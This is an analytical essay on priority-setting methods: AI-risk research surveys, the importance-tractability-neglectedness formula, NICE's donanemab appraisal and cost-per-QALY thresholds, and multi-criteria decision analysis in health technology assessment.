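Because they published the full table, readers can also check their list of the 15 most promising areas. They say they included only areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two areas on the list scored 3.86 and 3.5 for tractability. Applying this rule also produces 15 areas, but with "pluralistic value alignment" and "transparency, information asymmetries, and communication protocols" in place of those two. The published list appears to be the 15 areas with the highest scores for promise.

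Another 29 areas were left out of the ranking because two or fewer people rated them on at least one question. They include every area in fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Research on preventing AI from concentrating power is unranked, although the Delphi panel ranked that risk fourth by severity and second by concern. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research, a danger OpenAI now tracks, are also unranked. The small number of ratings may reflect whom the researchers reached more than how much these areas matter, since most participants who described their expertise were in machine learning or computer science.

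Recruitment is another problem, because the researchers started by inviting people who were first authors on important papers in each area. Many participants were therefore probably judging whether the area they had built a career in needed another $10 million, and the survey's introduction told them that the results would help guide funders. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check how much this mattered. Not everyone was promoting their own field, since raters gave some topics in deep learning theory an average of only 2 for importance. But 52 of the 53 participants found at least one area that was both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism, although you would also expect it if people were rating their own work.

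Multiplying the two averages assumes that the numbers measure amounts, but they measure agreement. Two people can strongly agree that research would significantly reduce severe harm even if one is thinking of 200 deaths and the other of 200 million. The ranking also depends on how the answers are numbered. Numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would move controlling access to AI systems from 44th place to 48th. That shift is small, but it could mislead a funder choosing between options with close scores.

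A more important limitation is that the ranking may depend on the budget. Access control scored 4.75 for importance, among the highest in the survey, but only 2.75 for tractability, probably because $10 million pays for little of the work of securing computer systems. A government with $500 million might reasonably rank it first. O'Brien and colleagues list important but less tractable areas separately as long-term opportunities.

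Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 agenda that presents the security company's work with the research organisation RAND, gives separate top-ten lists for importance and cost-effectiveness. Many of the most important priorities turned out to be among the hardest to carry out. Separate lists leave readers to weigh importance against cost-effectiveness themselves, but they also show the trade-off, which a single score can hide.

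### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Philanthropic funders often add a third factor, neglectedness, which reflects how little others are already doing. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the original framework. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into a formula. (80,000 Hours advises people on choosing careers that do good.) In the formula, the three factors multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

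good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

Suppose a disease causes the loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) worldwide each year. A QALY is one year of life in full health or its equivalent. Suppose also that the world spends $10 million a year on the disease and employs 100 people to work on it, and that doubling this effort would solve 1% of the problem.

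| Factor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1% of 1 million QALYs | 10,000 QALYs per 1% solved |
| Tractability | 1% solved ÷ 100% more resources | 0.01% solved per 1% more resources |
| Neglectedness | 1% of $10 million is $100,000 | 0.00001% more resources per extra dollar |

Multiplying the results gives 0.001 QALYs per dollar, or $1,000 per QALY.

Real problems vary so much in size and funding that 80,000 Hours usually uses logarithmic scores, in which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the factors. On these scales, the disease gets 8 points for importance, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability. The total of 20 corresponds to about 100 QALYs a year for each extra person working on the problem. This matches the example, in which another 100 people would save 10,000.

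The importance scale also contains weights. Reducing the risk of human extinction by 0.001% gets the same score as saving a million QALYs a year or adding $100 billion a year to world output. 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and admits it doesn't fully explain the reasoning behind them. Readers can change the weights and recalculate the scores, but they can't audit how 80,000 Hours arrived at the weights.

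The results also depend on how people define a problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. By the same logic, someone who wanted AI-assisted attacks on hospitals to rank highly could list them separately from cyberattacks in general.

Most of the criticism concerns neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours relies on it too heavily. Neglectedness matters indirectly, because people usually take the best opportunities first, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less than the one before. Its objection is that the framework is insensitive to how quickly returns fall. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, which 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, a dollar does ten times as much good in a $10 million field as in an otherwise similar $100 million field. If they grow with the square root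 of spending, it does only about three times as much.

The formula can handle both cases, but only if somebody knows what doubling the budget would achieve. Under the square-root pattern, doubling the larger field's budget would solve more of its problem, so a higher tractability score would make up for part of its lower neglectedness score. But anyone who knows what doubling the budget would achieve can divide the benefit by the cost directly, without scoring the three factors. In the disease example, $10 million buys 10,000 QALYs, or $1,000 per QALY.

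People can often look up a field's spending, but they have to guess its tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls the hardest of the three factors to score. If they give every field a similar guess, neglectedness decides much of the ranking. Another essay, *Evaluation Frameworks*, makes the related point that the three factors are only a proxy for the effect of a funder's own contribution. A proxy is still useful when nobody has a good direct estimate, as with most AI risks, and checking what others spend is an easy way to notice that a field is crowded. Neglectedness is a reason to look more closely at a problem, but a weak reason to fund it.

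*Against neglectedness* also argues that the framework fails when work does little good until all of it is finished. Securing a data centre can be like this, because locking nine doors out of ten may not stop a determined thief. 80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% improvement. That suits research that may or may not succeed, but not the first nine locks, which are almost worthless without the tenth.

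The two surveys supply different parts of the formula. The Delphi figures bear mainly on importance, so a funder would need other evidence on tractability and neglectedness. O'Brien and colleagues asked what an extra $10 million would achieve. A good answer already accounts for how crowded the field is, so a funder who multiplied their promise scores by a separate neglectedness score would count neglectedness twice. O'Brien and colleagues didn't collect figures on current spending, so their conclusion that tests for dangerous capabilities are underfunded relies largely on the participants' judgement.

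## How England's NICE decides what to fund

Funders who multiply importance, tractability and neglectedness usually have to guess what their extra money would achieve. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund, makes a serious attempt to estimate this for medicines. Its committees compare the health that a new medicine would add with its cost.

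NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, but it turned down donanemab, Eli Lilly's drug for early Alzheimer's disease, which removes a protein called amyloid from the brain. The final draft guidance, NICE's *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia caused by Alzheimer's disease* (2025), describes a trial in which 1,736 people received either the drug or a placebo. Both groups got worse over 76 weeks, but people on donanemab declined 22% less on one scale and 29% less on another. According to NICE's *Final draft guidance finds benefits of 2 Alzheimer's treatments remain too small*, the drug delays progression from mild to moderate disease by four to six months.

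### Cost per QALY

A QALY calculation multiplies years of life by a quality score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. The scores usually come from EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Analysts convert the answers into a score using the preferences of a sample of the public.

Suppose a patient will live for four more years at a quality of 0.6, which comes to 2.4 QALYs. An invented drug raises the quality to 0.8 for two of those years, so the total is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.8 QALYs, a gain of 0.4. If the drug costs £12,000 more than usual care, including the staff time to give it, the cost per QALY is £12,000 ÷ 0.4 = £30,000. (NICE also discounts future costs and benefits, which this example leaves out.)

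The £12,000 has to come from other NHS services. If those services produce one QALY for every £20,000, the transfer loses 0.6 QALYs. Funding the drug would then leave patients as a whole 0.2 QALYs worse off, although the people who got it would be better off. NICE's threshold represents this opportunity cost. A drug that costs less per QALY than the threshold should add more health than it displaces.

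For more than 20 years, NICE's standard range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine normally had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY, and that between the two figures a committee also considered factors such as uncertainty and innovation. In April 2026 the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000.

### More than two years on one drug

Since 2020, NICE has appraised nearly every new medicine, and every significant new use of an old one, unless there is a clear reason not to. It therefore did not have to choose donanemab over other topics, and this default keeps difficult drugs on its agenda. NICE has more discretion over clinical guidelines and devices. In 2024 it set up a central board to choose among possible topics, and it consulted the public on how the board should set priorities.

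Lilly opened the appraisal by submitting its evidence and an economic model. The model simulates patients from mild cognitive impairment through three stages of dementia to death, and adds up their costs and QALYs. An external assessment group, independent of Lilly, then reviewed the submission and made its own estimates. NHS England supplied some of the cost figures.

| | Lilly | Assessment group |
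|---|---|---|
| Years of full or partial benefit from up to 18 months of treatment | 14.5 | 9 |
| Cost of each infusion | £208 | £432, from NHS England |
| Carer's quality of life as dementia goes from mild to severe | falls by about 30% | falls from 0.80 to 0.76 |
| Cost per QALY | about £27,000 | about £68,000 |

The committee mostly preferred the group's inputs and arrived at about £69,000. The two sides could differ this much, despite a large trial, partly because placebo patients could switch to the drug after 18 months. Lilly followed patients for up to three years, but after the switch it could compare them only with a non-randomised outside group. In both models, most of the years of benefit come after that follow-up ends.

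The decision was clearer than the cost-effectiveness estimate. Because the evidence was so uncertain, the committee set the acceptable cost at around £20,000 per QALY, and even Lilly's estimate was higher. Lilly itself noted that, under some combinations of assumptions that included NHS England's infusion cost, the drug might not be cost-effective even if it were free. In those cases, the infusions, scans and appointments alone would cost more than the health gain was worth.

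The committee held part of each meeting in public, and NICE consulted after the first two. In its first draft guidance (2024), NICE rejected the drug and asked Lilly and NHS England for more information. It invited comments on questions including whether the committee had considered all the relevant evidence and interpreted it reasonably. NICE rejected the drug again in a second draft in February 2025 and in the final draft in June, and Lilly appealed.

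NICE's *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) records the hearing on 14 January 2026, which members of the public watched over Zoom. The panel had five members, including a NICE director, an industry representative and a lay representative. Appellants can't just argue that they would have decided differently. They have to show that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or made a recommendation that was unreasonable given the evidence. The panel upheld four of Lilly's seven points:

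- Lilly had only four days to study NHS England's explanation of the infusion cost. Checking it properly later took 58 hours.
- The committee gave Lilly no chance to answer criticisms of its long-term data.
- The committee could not show that it had considered a scenario that included unpaid care.
- The committee's scores for carers' quality of life were unreasonable.

On carers, the committee had followed its manual, which prefers the EQ-5D questionnaire. In the study it relied on, 37.8% of people caring for someone with mild Alzheimer's had a perfect score, as did 38.6% of those caring for someone with severe disease. Few people who have looked after a parent with severe dementia would believe that. The committee had tried to compensate by counting 1.8 carers for each patient, but the panel thought this inadequate and called it illogical to keep using the questionnaire. Consistency is one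 of the main attractions of a formal method, but here it led the committee to keep using a measure that worked badly for carers.

(The panel's decision repeatedly gives the drop in carers' scores as "0.04%". A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 is 5%. Readers can catch the slip because the decision also gives both scores.)

The appeal sent the drug back to the committee, which met for a fourth time on 8 July 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) reports that by the end of that month Eisai, which makes the similar drug lecanemab, had accepted the committee's assumptions as a basis for price talks, but Lilly had not. BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block* reports that in November the NHS still wasn't routinely funding either drug, and that Cameron, the former prime minister, had joined 48 dementia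 specialists and former health ministers in calling for a dedicated fund.

### Is the threshold too high?

A threshold meant to represent what the NHS gives up should be based on a measurement of that loss, but NICE's original range reflected the pattern of its own early decisions. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York compared local health spending with deaths and estimated that the NHS produced an extra QALY for about £13,000. In a December 2024 *Lancet* study, Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied a figure of £15,000 to the medicines NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. The medicines added about 3.75 million QALYs and cost about £75 billion. At £15,000 each, the same money would have bought 5 million QALYs from other services, so on this estimate the recommendations left the population with a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs.

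These estimates are open to challenge, partly because the York team had good data on deaths but had to infer much of the effect on quality of life. Their spending data also date from 2008. Adjusting £13,000 for general inflation gives a little over £20,000 today, which is still below the bottom of the new range. Drug companies point out that the old range lost much of its real value because it wasn't raised with inflation, and they argue that low prices discourage research and keep new medicines out of Britain. Those are reasons to pay more for innovation, but they don't show that the NHS gets less health from its other spending than York estimated.

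The increase in NICE's thresholds was part of a trade deal with the United States (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, 2025), not a response to new evidence on opportunity cost. The government changed the regulations so that the health secretary could direct NICE on its thresholds. The blogger occamresearch, in *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, objected that a trade negotiation had settled the matter rather than a review of the evidence. NICE replied, in effect, that the elected government should decide how much to spend in a tax-funded service.

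NICE's threshold doesn't set the NHS budget. If ministers raise the threshold and add enough money to cover the extra medicines, other patients need not lose anything. If they don't add enough, the money comes out of other services. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year under the higher threshold. In November the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Nobody can list the patients who would lose out, because they are spread across clinics and waiting lists and don't know they are affected.

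For appraisals already under way, NICE planned to add £5,000 automatically to the limit the committee had chosen. The same adjustment would raise donanemab's limit to about £25,000. That is still below Lilly's original £27,000, though the appeal has reopened some of the inputs.

### Extra weight for severe illness

Under the basic rule, a QALY has the same value whoever gets it. Since 2022 NICE has made an exception for severe conditions by multiplying the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7. For the invented drug, a weight of 1.2 turns 0.4 QALYs into 0.48 and lowers the cost per QALY from £30,000 to £25,000. A weight of 1.7 lowers it to about £17,600.

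NICE defines severity as the future health that patients lose under current treatment, compared with people of the same age and sex who don't have the condition. A loss of at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of the expected total, gets the 1.2 weight. A loss of at least 18 QALYs, or 95%, gets 1.7. The weights replaced a more generous rule for treatments at the end of life. NICE chose them so that the new system would cost the NHS about the same as the old one, which means they don't simply measure how much more the public cares about severe illness.

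Donanemab got no extra weight. Patients in Lilly's model start at 73, when a typical person might expect about nine more QALYs, so they couldn't lose 12. Older patients can qualify only through the percentage test, and mild Alzheimer's doesn't take away 85% of their remaining health. The calculation also leaves out carers, who bear much of the burden of dementia. A weight of 1.7 would have cut the committee's figure from £69,000 per QALY to about £41,000, which is still too high.

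NICE makes other exceptions, including a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases. In 2026 it changed both its standard cost-per-QALY threshold and how it turns questionnaire answers into the quality scores used to calculate QALYs. Writing for the drug industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warns in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that the new scoring could count against medicines that improve life without extending it.

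### Accountability for reasonableness

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued in the 1990s that people will never fully agree on how to share out limited health care, so the decisions have to be made through a process they can accept. They called their account "accountability for reasonableness", and it sets four conditions for such a process.

Publicity requires decision-makers to publish their decisions and reasons. NICE does this unusually well. For donanemab, it published 54 pages of final draft guidance, along with the committee's papers and slides. But it redacted the discounted price and much of Lilly's long-term data, so an outsider can't reproduce the £69,000. The guidance also didn't explain why the committee had left the cost of redesigning dementia services out of its figures for both Alzheimer's drugs. At the appeal, a NICE official admitted this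 omission and explained that charging the cost to either drug would have been unfair.

Relevance means giving reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet health needs with limited money. Cost per QALY meets this test, at least as one consideration among several. NICE's treatment of unpaid care is more doubtful, because its standard analysis counts only costs to the NHS and social services. Lilly told the panel that families' unpaid work makes up half the cost of dementia care, nearly £21 billion a year in the UK. The new threshold has the weakest case, because a patient who loses a service could reasonably question whether American tariffs are a relevant reason.

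The appeal condition calls for a way to dispute and revise decisions. Lilly's case shows that NICE's appeals are more than a formality, because the panel made the committee reconsider inputs that strongly affected the result. The process is also lopsided, because patient groups can appeal but usually want the drug approved, as its manufacturer does. The unidentified patients who would be harmed by a bad approval have no group or lawyer to represent them, and rely on the committee, which is supposed to consider their interests.

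Enforcement means somebody makes sure the decision-makers meet the other three conditions. NICE works under regulations, the courts can review what it does, and the NHS must normally fund a recommended medicine within three months.

Daniels and Sabin intended the four conditions to make decisions legitimate, but a decision that meets all four can still be wrong. For example, a committee could publish its reasons and hear appeals but still use a bad estimate of how long a drug works.

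### What bodies that rank AI risks could copy

NICE publishes its reasons, holds consultations and allows appeals, so people can check its decisions. It can also calculate them, because it has trial data, a common unit of benefit and a budget that gives the unit a price. People who admire NICE's rigour tend to conflate checking with calculation, but the bodies that rank AI risks could adopt many of NICE's checking procedures without having the inputs needed to calculate a ranking.

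| | Reasons | Formal appeal | Evidence | Common unit | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | published, with redactions | yes | trials and modelling | QALY | NHS budget |
| UK risk register | scenarios, but not all the scores | no | past events and judgement | impact levels | none attached |
| OpenAI's framework | tests, but few verdicts | no | tests of capability | none across categories | none published |
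| Delphi study of AI risks | open data | no, but anyone can reanalyse it | expert estimates | severity levels | none |

Only one of the US sector assessments that GAO audited gave likelihoods, so they provided even less data for calculating risk. The EU code is closer to NICE on enforcement because a law backs it.

Most of the gaps in the columns for reasons and appeals would be easy to fill. OpenAI could publish every danger it considered, say which test each one failed, and let outsiders appeal on grounds like NICE's. Its decision to stop tracking persuasion would have made a good first case. Critics said the company had answered a mild scenario and ignored an extreme one, which resembles Lilly's successful complaint that NICE's committee hadn't considered a scenario with unpaid care. OpenAI might still have won, but it would have had to show its reasoning. OpenAI would also need an independent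 panel. NICE separates the company that submits the evidence, the group that criticises it and the committee that decides, while OpenAI's leaders control all three roles for their own products.

The evidence, the unit and the budget are harder to supply for AI risks. No one can run a trial of loss of control, and there is no agreed way to weigh a death against a stolen election. A government could set aside a fixed sum for reducing AI risks, and its officials would then at least have to compare programmes, for example by scoring them on several criteria at once. They would still need to know what each programme achieves. Two teams using the same trial of 1,736 people estimated costs per QALY that differed by a factor of 2.5, so estimates for AI risks, which have no trial behind them, could easily differ by a factor of 100.

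NICE's procedure is also slow. *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports that NICE is piloting a shorter initial assessment, which would take six months instead of twelve. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its Critical level. An appeal like Lilly's could not have finished in time to affect that release, but it could work for the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks, which has kept the same three categories since April 2025.

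## Multi-criteria scoring in health technology assessment

NICE's committees consider factors other than cost per QALY, but most of these have no published weight. Some health economists want agencies to score such factors openly, using MCDA.

Tony, Wagner and colleagues (2011) argued in *Bridging health technology assessment (HTA) with multicriteria decision analyses (MCDA)* that cost-effectiveness alone ignores how severe a disease is, whether patients have alternatives, whether access is fair and how a treatment affects the budget. They wrote that agencies such as NICE considered these factors, but not consistently or openly. (NICE has since added severity weights.) Baltussen, Marsh and colleagues (2019) mention in *Multicriteria Decision Analysis to Support Health Technology Assessment Agencies* that cost per QALY also leaves out whether a treatment saves families from ruinous medical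 bills, an omission that matters most in poorer countries.

Defenders of cost-effectiveness analysis think this criticism is aimed at a position nobody holds. In *Does MCDA Trump CEA?*, Campillo-Artero, Puig-Junoy and Culyer (2018) wrote that they knew of no analyst who thought good value for money was enough to justify funding a treatment, though they consider it necessary. Both sides therefore accept that other criteria matter, but disagree about whether to turn them into numbers.

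### Scoring a painkiller in Ontario

Mireille Goetghebeur and colleagues introduced EVIDEM (Evidence and Value: Impact on Decision Making), a widely used scoring system, in 2008. Tony, Goetghebeur and colleagues tested it with the drug committee of Ontario's Workplace Safety and Insurance Board, which pays for the care of injured workers. In 2016 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, published guidance on multi-criteria scoring. Its report, *Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis for Health Care Decision Making* (Marsh, IJzerman and colleagues), sets out eight steps: define the problem, choose criteria, measure each option's performance, score it, weight the criteria, combine the scores and weights, deal with uncertainty, and report and examine the findings.

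The Ontario committee assessed how valuable tramadol, a weak opioid, is for chronic pain not caused by cancer. Marsh and colleagues advise analysts to decide, when defining the problem, whether to rank several options or value a single one, and whether they will reuse the model. EVIDEM is designed for repeated use, but the committee scored only tramadol.

Next come the criteria. ISPOR's guidance calls for a set that covers everything relevant, leaves out anything unnecessary, doesn't count the same benefit twice, and lets people judge each criterion without knowing the scores on the others. Earlier health care studies used 8.2 criteria on average. EVIDEM had 14 at the time:

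- disease severity and the number of people affected
- improvements in effectiveness, safety and outcomes reported by patients
- public health interest and the type of medical service
- clinical guidelines and the limitations of existing treatments
- effect on the health plan's budget, cost-effectiveness and effect on other spending
- completeness of the evidence, and its relevance and validity

For six further questions, on matters such as fairness and pressure from interest groups, members recorded only whether each one counted for the drug, against it or neither way, without giving a numerical score.

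To measure performance, the researchers compiled a report from 69 references, arranged by criterion. Tramadol reduced pain in trials about as much as other painkillers did. Most of the patients were older people with osteoarthritis, a poor match for injured workers, and the trials lasted only a few weeks.

The nine members had already weighted the criteria from 1 to 5, so that they could use the same weights for other drugs. They gave the highest average weight, 4.6, to improvement in effectiveness and the lowest, 3.1, to the limitations of existing treatments. Then they scored tramadol from 0 to 3 on each criterion. It got 2.6 for the number of people affected, 1.9 for disease severity and 1.0 for improvement in effectiveness.

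EVIDEM divides each member's weights by their total and each score by 3, then combines them with the additive model. With the committee's averages, disease severity had about 7.5% of the weight and contributed 0.075 × 1.9 ÷ 3 = 0.048. Effectiveness had about 8.6% of the weight but contributed only 0.029. The final value, averaged over the members, was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drug would approach 1 if it cured a severe, widespread disease with few other treatments, and saved the health system a lot of money.

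The committee found the value of 0.44 hard to interpret. Members wanted to see values for other drugs, and some were reluctant to base decisions on a cut-off. But the committee liked having to think about every criterion, and one member said the exercise raised aspects they would not otherwise have considered.

The weights made almost no difference. The unweighted average score across all the criteria was 1.31 out of 3, or 0.44, the same as the weighted score. Part of the reason is that the weighting scale runs only from 1 to 5. A member who cared about almost nothing except effectiveness could give it 5 and the other 13 criteria 1 each, and effectiveness would still have only 5/18 (28%) of the total weight. The members also rated each criterion's importance in general, instead of comparing how much it would matter to move from a stated worst level to a stated best level on each one. Marsh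 and colleagues warn that such direct ratings tend to produce weights that are too similar.

### Two reflux drugs in China

A later application compared two drugs, which is closer to what EVIDEM is for. In *Evaluating vonoprazan and tegoprazan for gastroesophageal reflux disease treatment in Chinese Healthcare*, Xue, Du and colleagues (2024) had a 14-member hospital committee score two new treatments for acid reflux using EVIDEM's tenth edition, which has 13 criteria. Criteria that compare a drug with existing treatment are scored from −5 to 5, where 0 means no difference. The others are scored from 0 to 5.

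| Criterion | Vonoprazan | Tegoprazan |
|---|---|---|
| Disease severity | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Number of people affected | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Unmet need | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparative effectiveness | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Comparative safety | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Health as patients perceive it | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Preventive benefit | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Therapeutic benefit | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Cost of the drug | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Other medical costs | 1.3 | 0 |
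| Non-medical costs | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of evidence | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Guidelines and expert consensus | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| **Weighted value (0 to 1)** | **0.59** | **0.54** |

Vonoprazan won narrowly, and the table shows why. Before weighting, its scores add up to 3.8 points more than tegoprazan's, and 2.8 of those points come from costs. An eight-week course of tegoprazan was 12% more expensive, which lowered its score by 1.5 points, three times the gap between the drugs' effectiveness scores. The other 1.3 cost points come from an economic evaluation that favoured vonoprazan. Xue and colleagues found no such study of tegoprazan and gave it 0, so about a third of the unweighted gap is due to a missing study.

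The safety scores look wrong. According to the committee's evidence, both drugs were about as safe as existing treatment, which should earn 0 on the published scale, but they got 3.0 and 3.1. Correcting this would lower both totals by similar amounts and leave vonoprazan ahead. The correction would matter more if the hospital compared these values with those of drugs for other diseases. Xue and colleagues also describe the weighting in two ways, as ratings on a five-point scale and as the result of comparing criteria in pairs, so an outsider can't be sure how to repeat the weighting.

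### How consistent the scores are

At least two weeks after the Ontario workshops, the nine members weighted the criteria and scored tramadol again. The committee's average value was again 0.44. Individual members' answers varied more, although they repeated 65% of their weights and 79% of their scores exactly and changed nearly all the others by one point. The agreement between their first and second values for the drug was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. Tony and colleagues call this fair to good, which seems reasonable for people, but it is little evidence about the stability of rankings because the members scored only one drug.

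Individual committee members' values for tramadol ranged from 0.36 to 0.61. In an earlier pilot, 13 Canadian stakeholders valued ten medicines, and the medicines' average values ranged from 0.42 to 0.64. Members therefore differed on one drug slightly more than the average values of ten drugs differed in the pilot. Averaging over a panel removes much of the variation between members, but a committee with different members could still rank drugs with similar scores differently.

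There is less evidence on whether panels agree with each other. Marsh and colleagues report that preferences differ between experts and patients, and among patients, and suggest that one workshop may not represent everybody. The weights in another EVIDEM study, *Does technique matter* (van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014), are consistent with this. Dutch and Canadian students gave the most weight to the number of people affected, whereas Ontario's committee had put effectiveness first.

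Van Til and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the way people are asked for weights matters. All 60 students rated the 14 criteria on the five-point scale. Each student also used one of four other methods: ranking the criteria and dividing 100 points among them, comparing them in pairs, picking the best and worst from sets of four, or rating them again in a hierarchy. The researchers then applied the weights to existing scores for a health intervention.

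The choice of method hardly changed the group's average value for the intervention, which stayed between 45.2% and 46.6% of the maximum. But seven different criteria ranked in the top three under at least one method, and Van Til and colleagues report that individual students' rankings changed by six to eight places. That is presumably the largest move in each student's ranking, since the average move among 14 criteria can't exceed seven. With pairwise comparison, individual students' values for the intervention ranged from 38% to 59%.

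They conclude that the choice of method has a negligible effect on group decisions. That conclusion may be too strong. When 14 weights are all fairly similar, the total stays close to the plain average of the scores, so it would be stable even if people's weights meant very little. A better test would check whether the choice of method changes the order of several treatments with close totals.

Consistency also does not show that scoring improves decisions. Marsh and colleagues knew of only one study comparing decisions made with and without MCDA, and it concerned choices that patients make with their doctors, not an agency's funding decisions.

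### Four objections

Much of the dispute about MCDA in health care concerns the arithmetic. Some of the problems are easy to create by accident.

Overlapping criteria can change a ranking by counting the same benefit twice. Suppose a panel gives half the weight to effectiveness and half to safety. Drug A scores 80 on effectiveness and 40 on safety, drug B scores 50 and 80, and B wins by 65 to 60. The panel then replaces effectiveness with two criteria, the share of patients who improve by at least 20% and the share who improve by at least 50%. If each drug gets its old effectiveness score on both and all three criteria have equal weight, A wins by 67 to 60. Anyone who improves by at least 50% has also improved by at least 20%, so those patients count towards both criteria.

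Baltussen and colleagues found double counting in 25 of 35 studies that used scores and weights. They consider it a fault in the design of these exercises, not in MCDA itself. In its guidance, ISPOR advises analysts to look for overlap between criteria, but notes that criteria can be correlated without overlapping. For example, a drug's effects on pain and sleep may rise together, but patients can value both.

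EVIDEM's developers also responded to the problem of double counting. By the tenth edition they had removed cost-effectiveness from the core criteria because it combined data that other criteria already covered. Campillo-Artero and colleagues still objected that "comparative outcomes" and "type of benefit" overlap, and argued in a later letter that blurred definitions create biases that are virtually impossible to allow for. The reflux study supports their objection. Its 1.3 points for "other medical costs" rest on a cost-effectiveness finding that vonoprazan produced extra QALYs at a lower cost than older drugs. The committee had already scored the drug's health benefits and price, so this score counted both again. Careful analysts can avoid such double counting, but if most don't, an agency can take little reassurance from calling it a design fault.

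Adding up weighted scores can mislead when the criteria depend on each other. The severity of a disease, for example, is a reason to value a treatment only if the treatment works. In a South Korean study of cancer drugs, described by Baltussen and colleagues, participants gave clinical benefit a weight of 22%. A drug that did nothing for patients but got full marks on everything else would score 78 out of 100, while one with full marks for clinical benefit and half marks elsewhere would score 61. Tramadol likewise got about a quarter of its value, roughly 0.11, because chronic pain is severe and common, and a sugar pill given for chronic pain would get the same 0.11.

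One remedy, as with the likelihood and severity of a risk, is to multiply. Marsh and colleagues give a formula used to evaluate a community health service in South Australia:

U = U_h × (1 + W₁D₁ + … + W_nD_n)

U is the overall value, U_h is the score for individual health, and each D is a score on another criterion with weight W. If a treatment scores 60 for health and 0.4 on one other criterion with a weight of 0.5, its value is 60 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 72. If its health score is 0, its value is 0 whatever its other scores are.

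Such formulas are harder for people to understand, and analysts find it harder to establish which formula matches people's preferences. Sometimes merging two criteria is enough. A patient can't say how bad an extra dose would be without knowing whether it is a pill or an injection, but can easily compare "a pill twice a day" with "an injection twice a week". An agency could also reject treatments with no clinical benefit before scoring.

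An agency with £10 million is considering three programmes and treats cost as one more criterion alongside benefit. Programme A costs £10 million and has a benefit score of 90. B and C cost £5 million each and have benefit scores of 60 and 55. The cost score runs from 100 for a free programme to 0 for one that takes the whole budget. The agency gives benefit a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2.

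| Programme | Cost | Benefit | Cost score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 million | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| B | £5 million | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| C | £5 million | 55 | 50 | 54 |

A ranks first and uses up the budget, but B and C together would have cost the same and produced 115 points of benefit. Under these weights, £10 million is worth 25 points, because 0.2 × 100 equals 0.8 × 25. The people who chose the weights had no way of knowing what the money could do elsewhere.

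The main complaint of Campillo-Artero and colleagues concerns the benefit that other patients lose when an agency funds a new drug. If benefit has many dimensions, so does this lost benefit, and an agency that values severity and fairness in the new drug should also value them in the services it displaces. They also accuse MCDA's supporters of confusing expenditure with opportunity cost. A similar confusion arose in Ontario, where seven of the nine members marked tramadol down on "opportunity cost". The reason noted was its higher price than comparable medicines, not the benefit that other patients would lose.

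MCDA's defenders largely concede the point. Baltussen and colleagues found that 29 of the 36 studies they reviewed included cost as a criterion. They advise leaving cost out of the score and dividing it by the benefit afterwards, which would put B and C ahead of A here. Marsh and colleagues add that cost and benefit must cover the same number of patients. If the score is the benefit to one patient but the cost is for the whole country, the ratio favours cheap treatments. They also point out that opportunity cost is hard to measure with any method, as the long dispute about NICE's threshold shows. Still, the threshold gives committees a figure to argue about, and nobody has a comparable figure for a point of MCDA value.

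Some analysts score each criterion from 0 for the worst option under comparison to 100 for the best, so adding an option can reverse the order of the others. Suppose drug A adds 20 months of life and drug B adds 10, while 60% of patients on A and 80% on B avoid serious side effects. With a weight of 0.6 on survival and 0.4 on safety, A beats B by 60 to 40. If the analysts then add drug C, which adds no months of life and lets 70% of patients avoid serious side effects, B's survival score rises from 0 to 50 and B beats A by 70 to 60.

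| Drug | Months gained | Free of serious side effects | Total before C | Total after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 80% | 40 | 70 |
| C | 0 | 70% | – | 20 |

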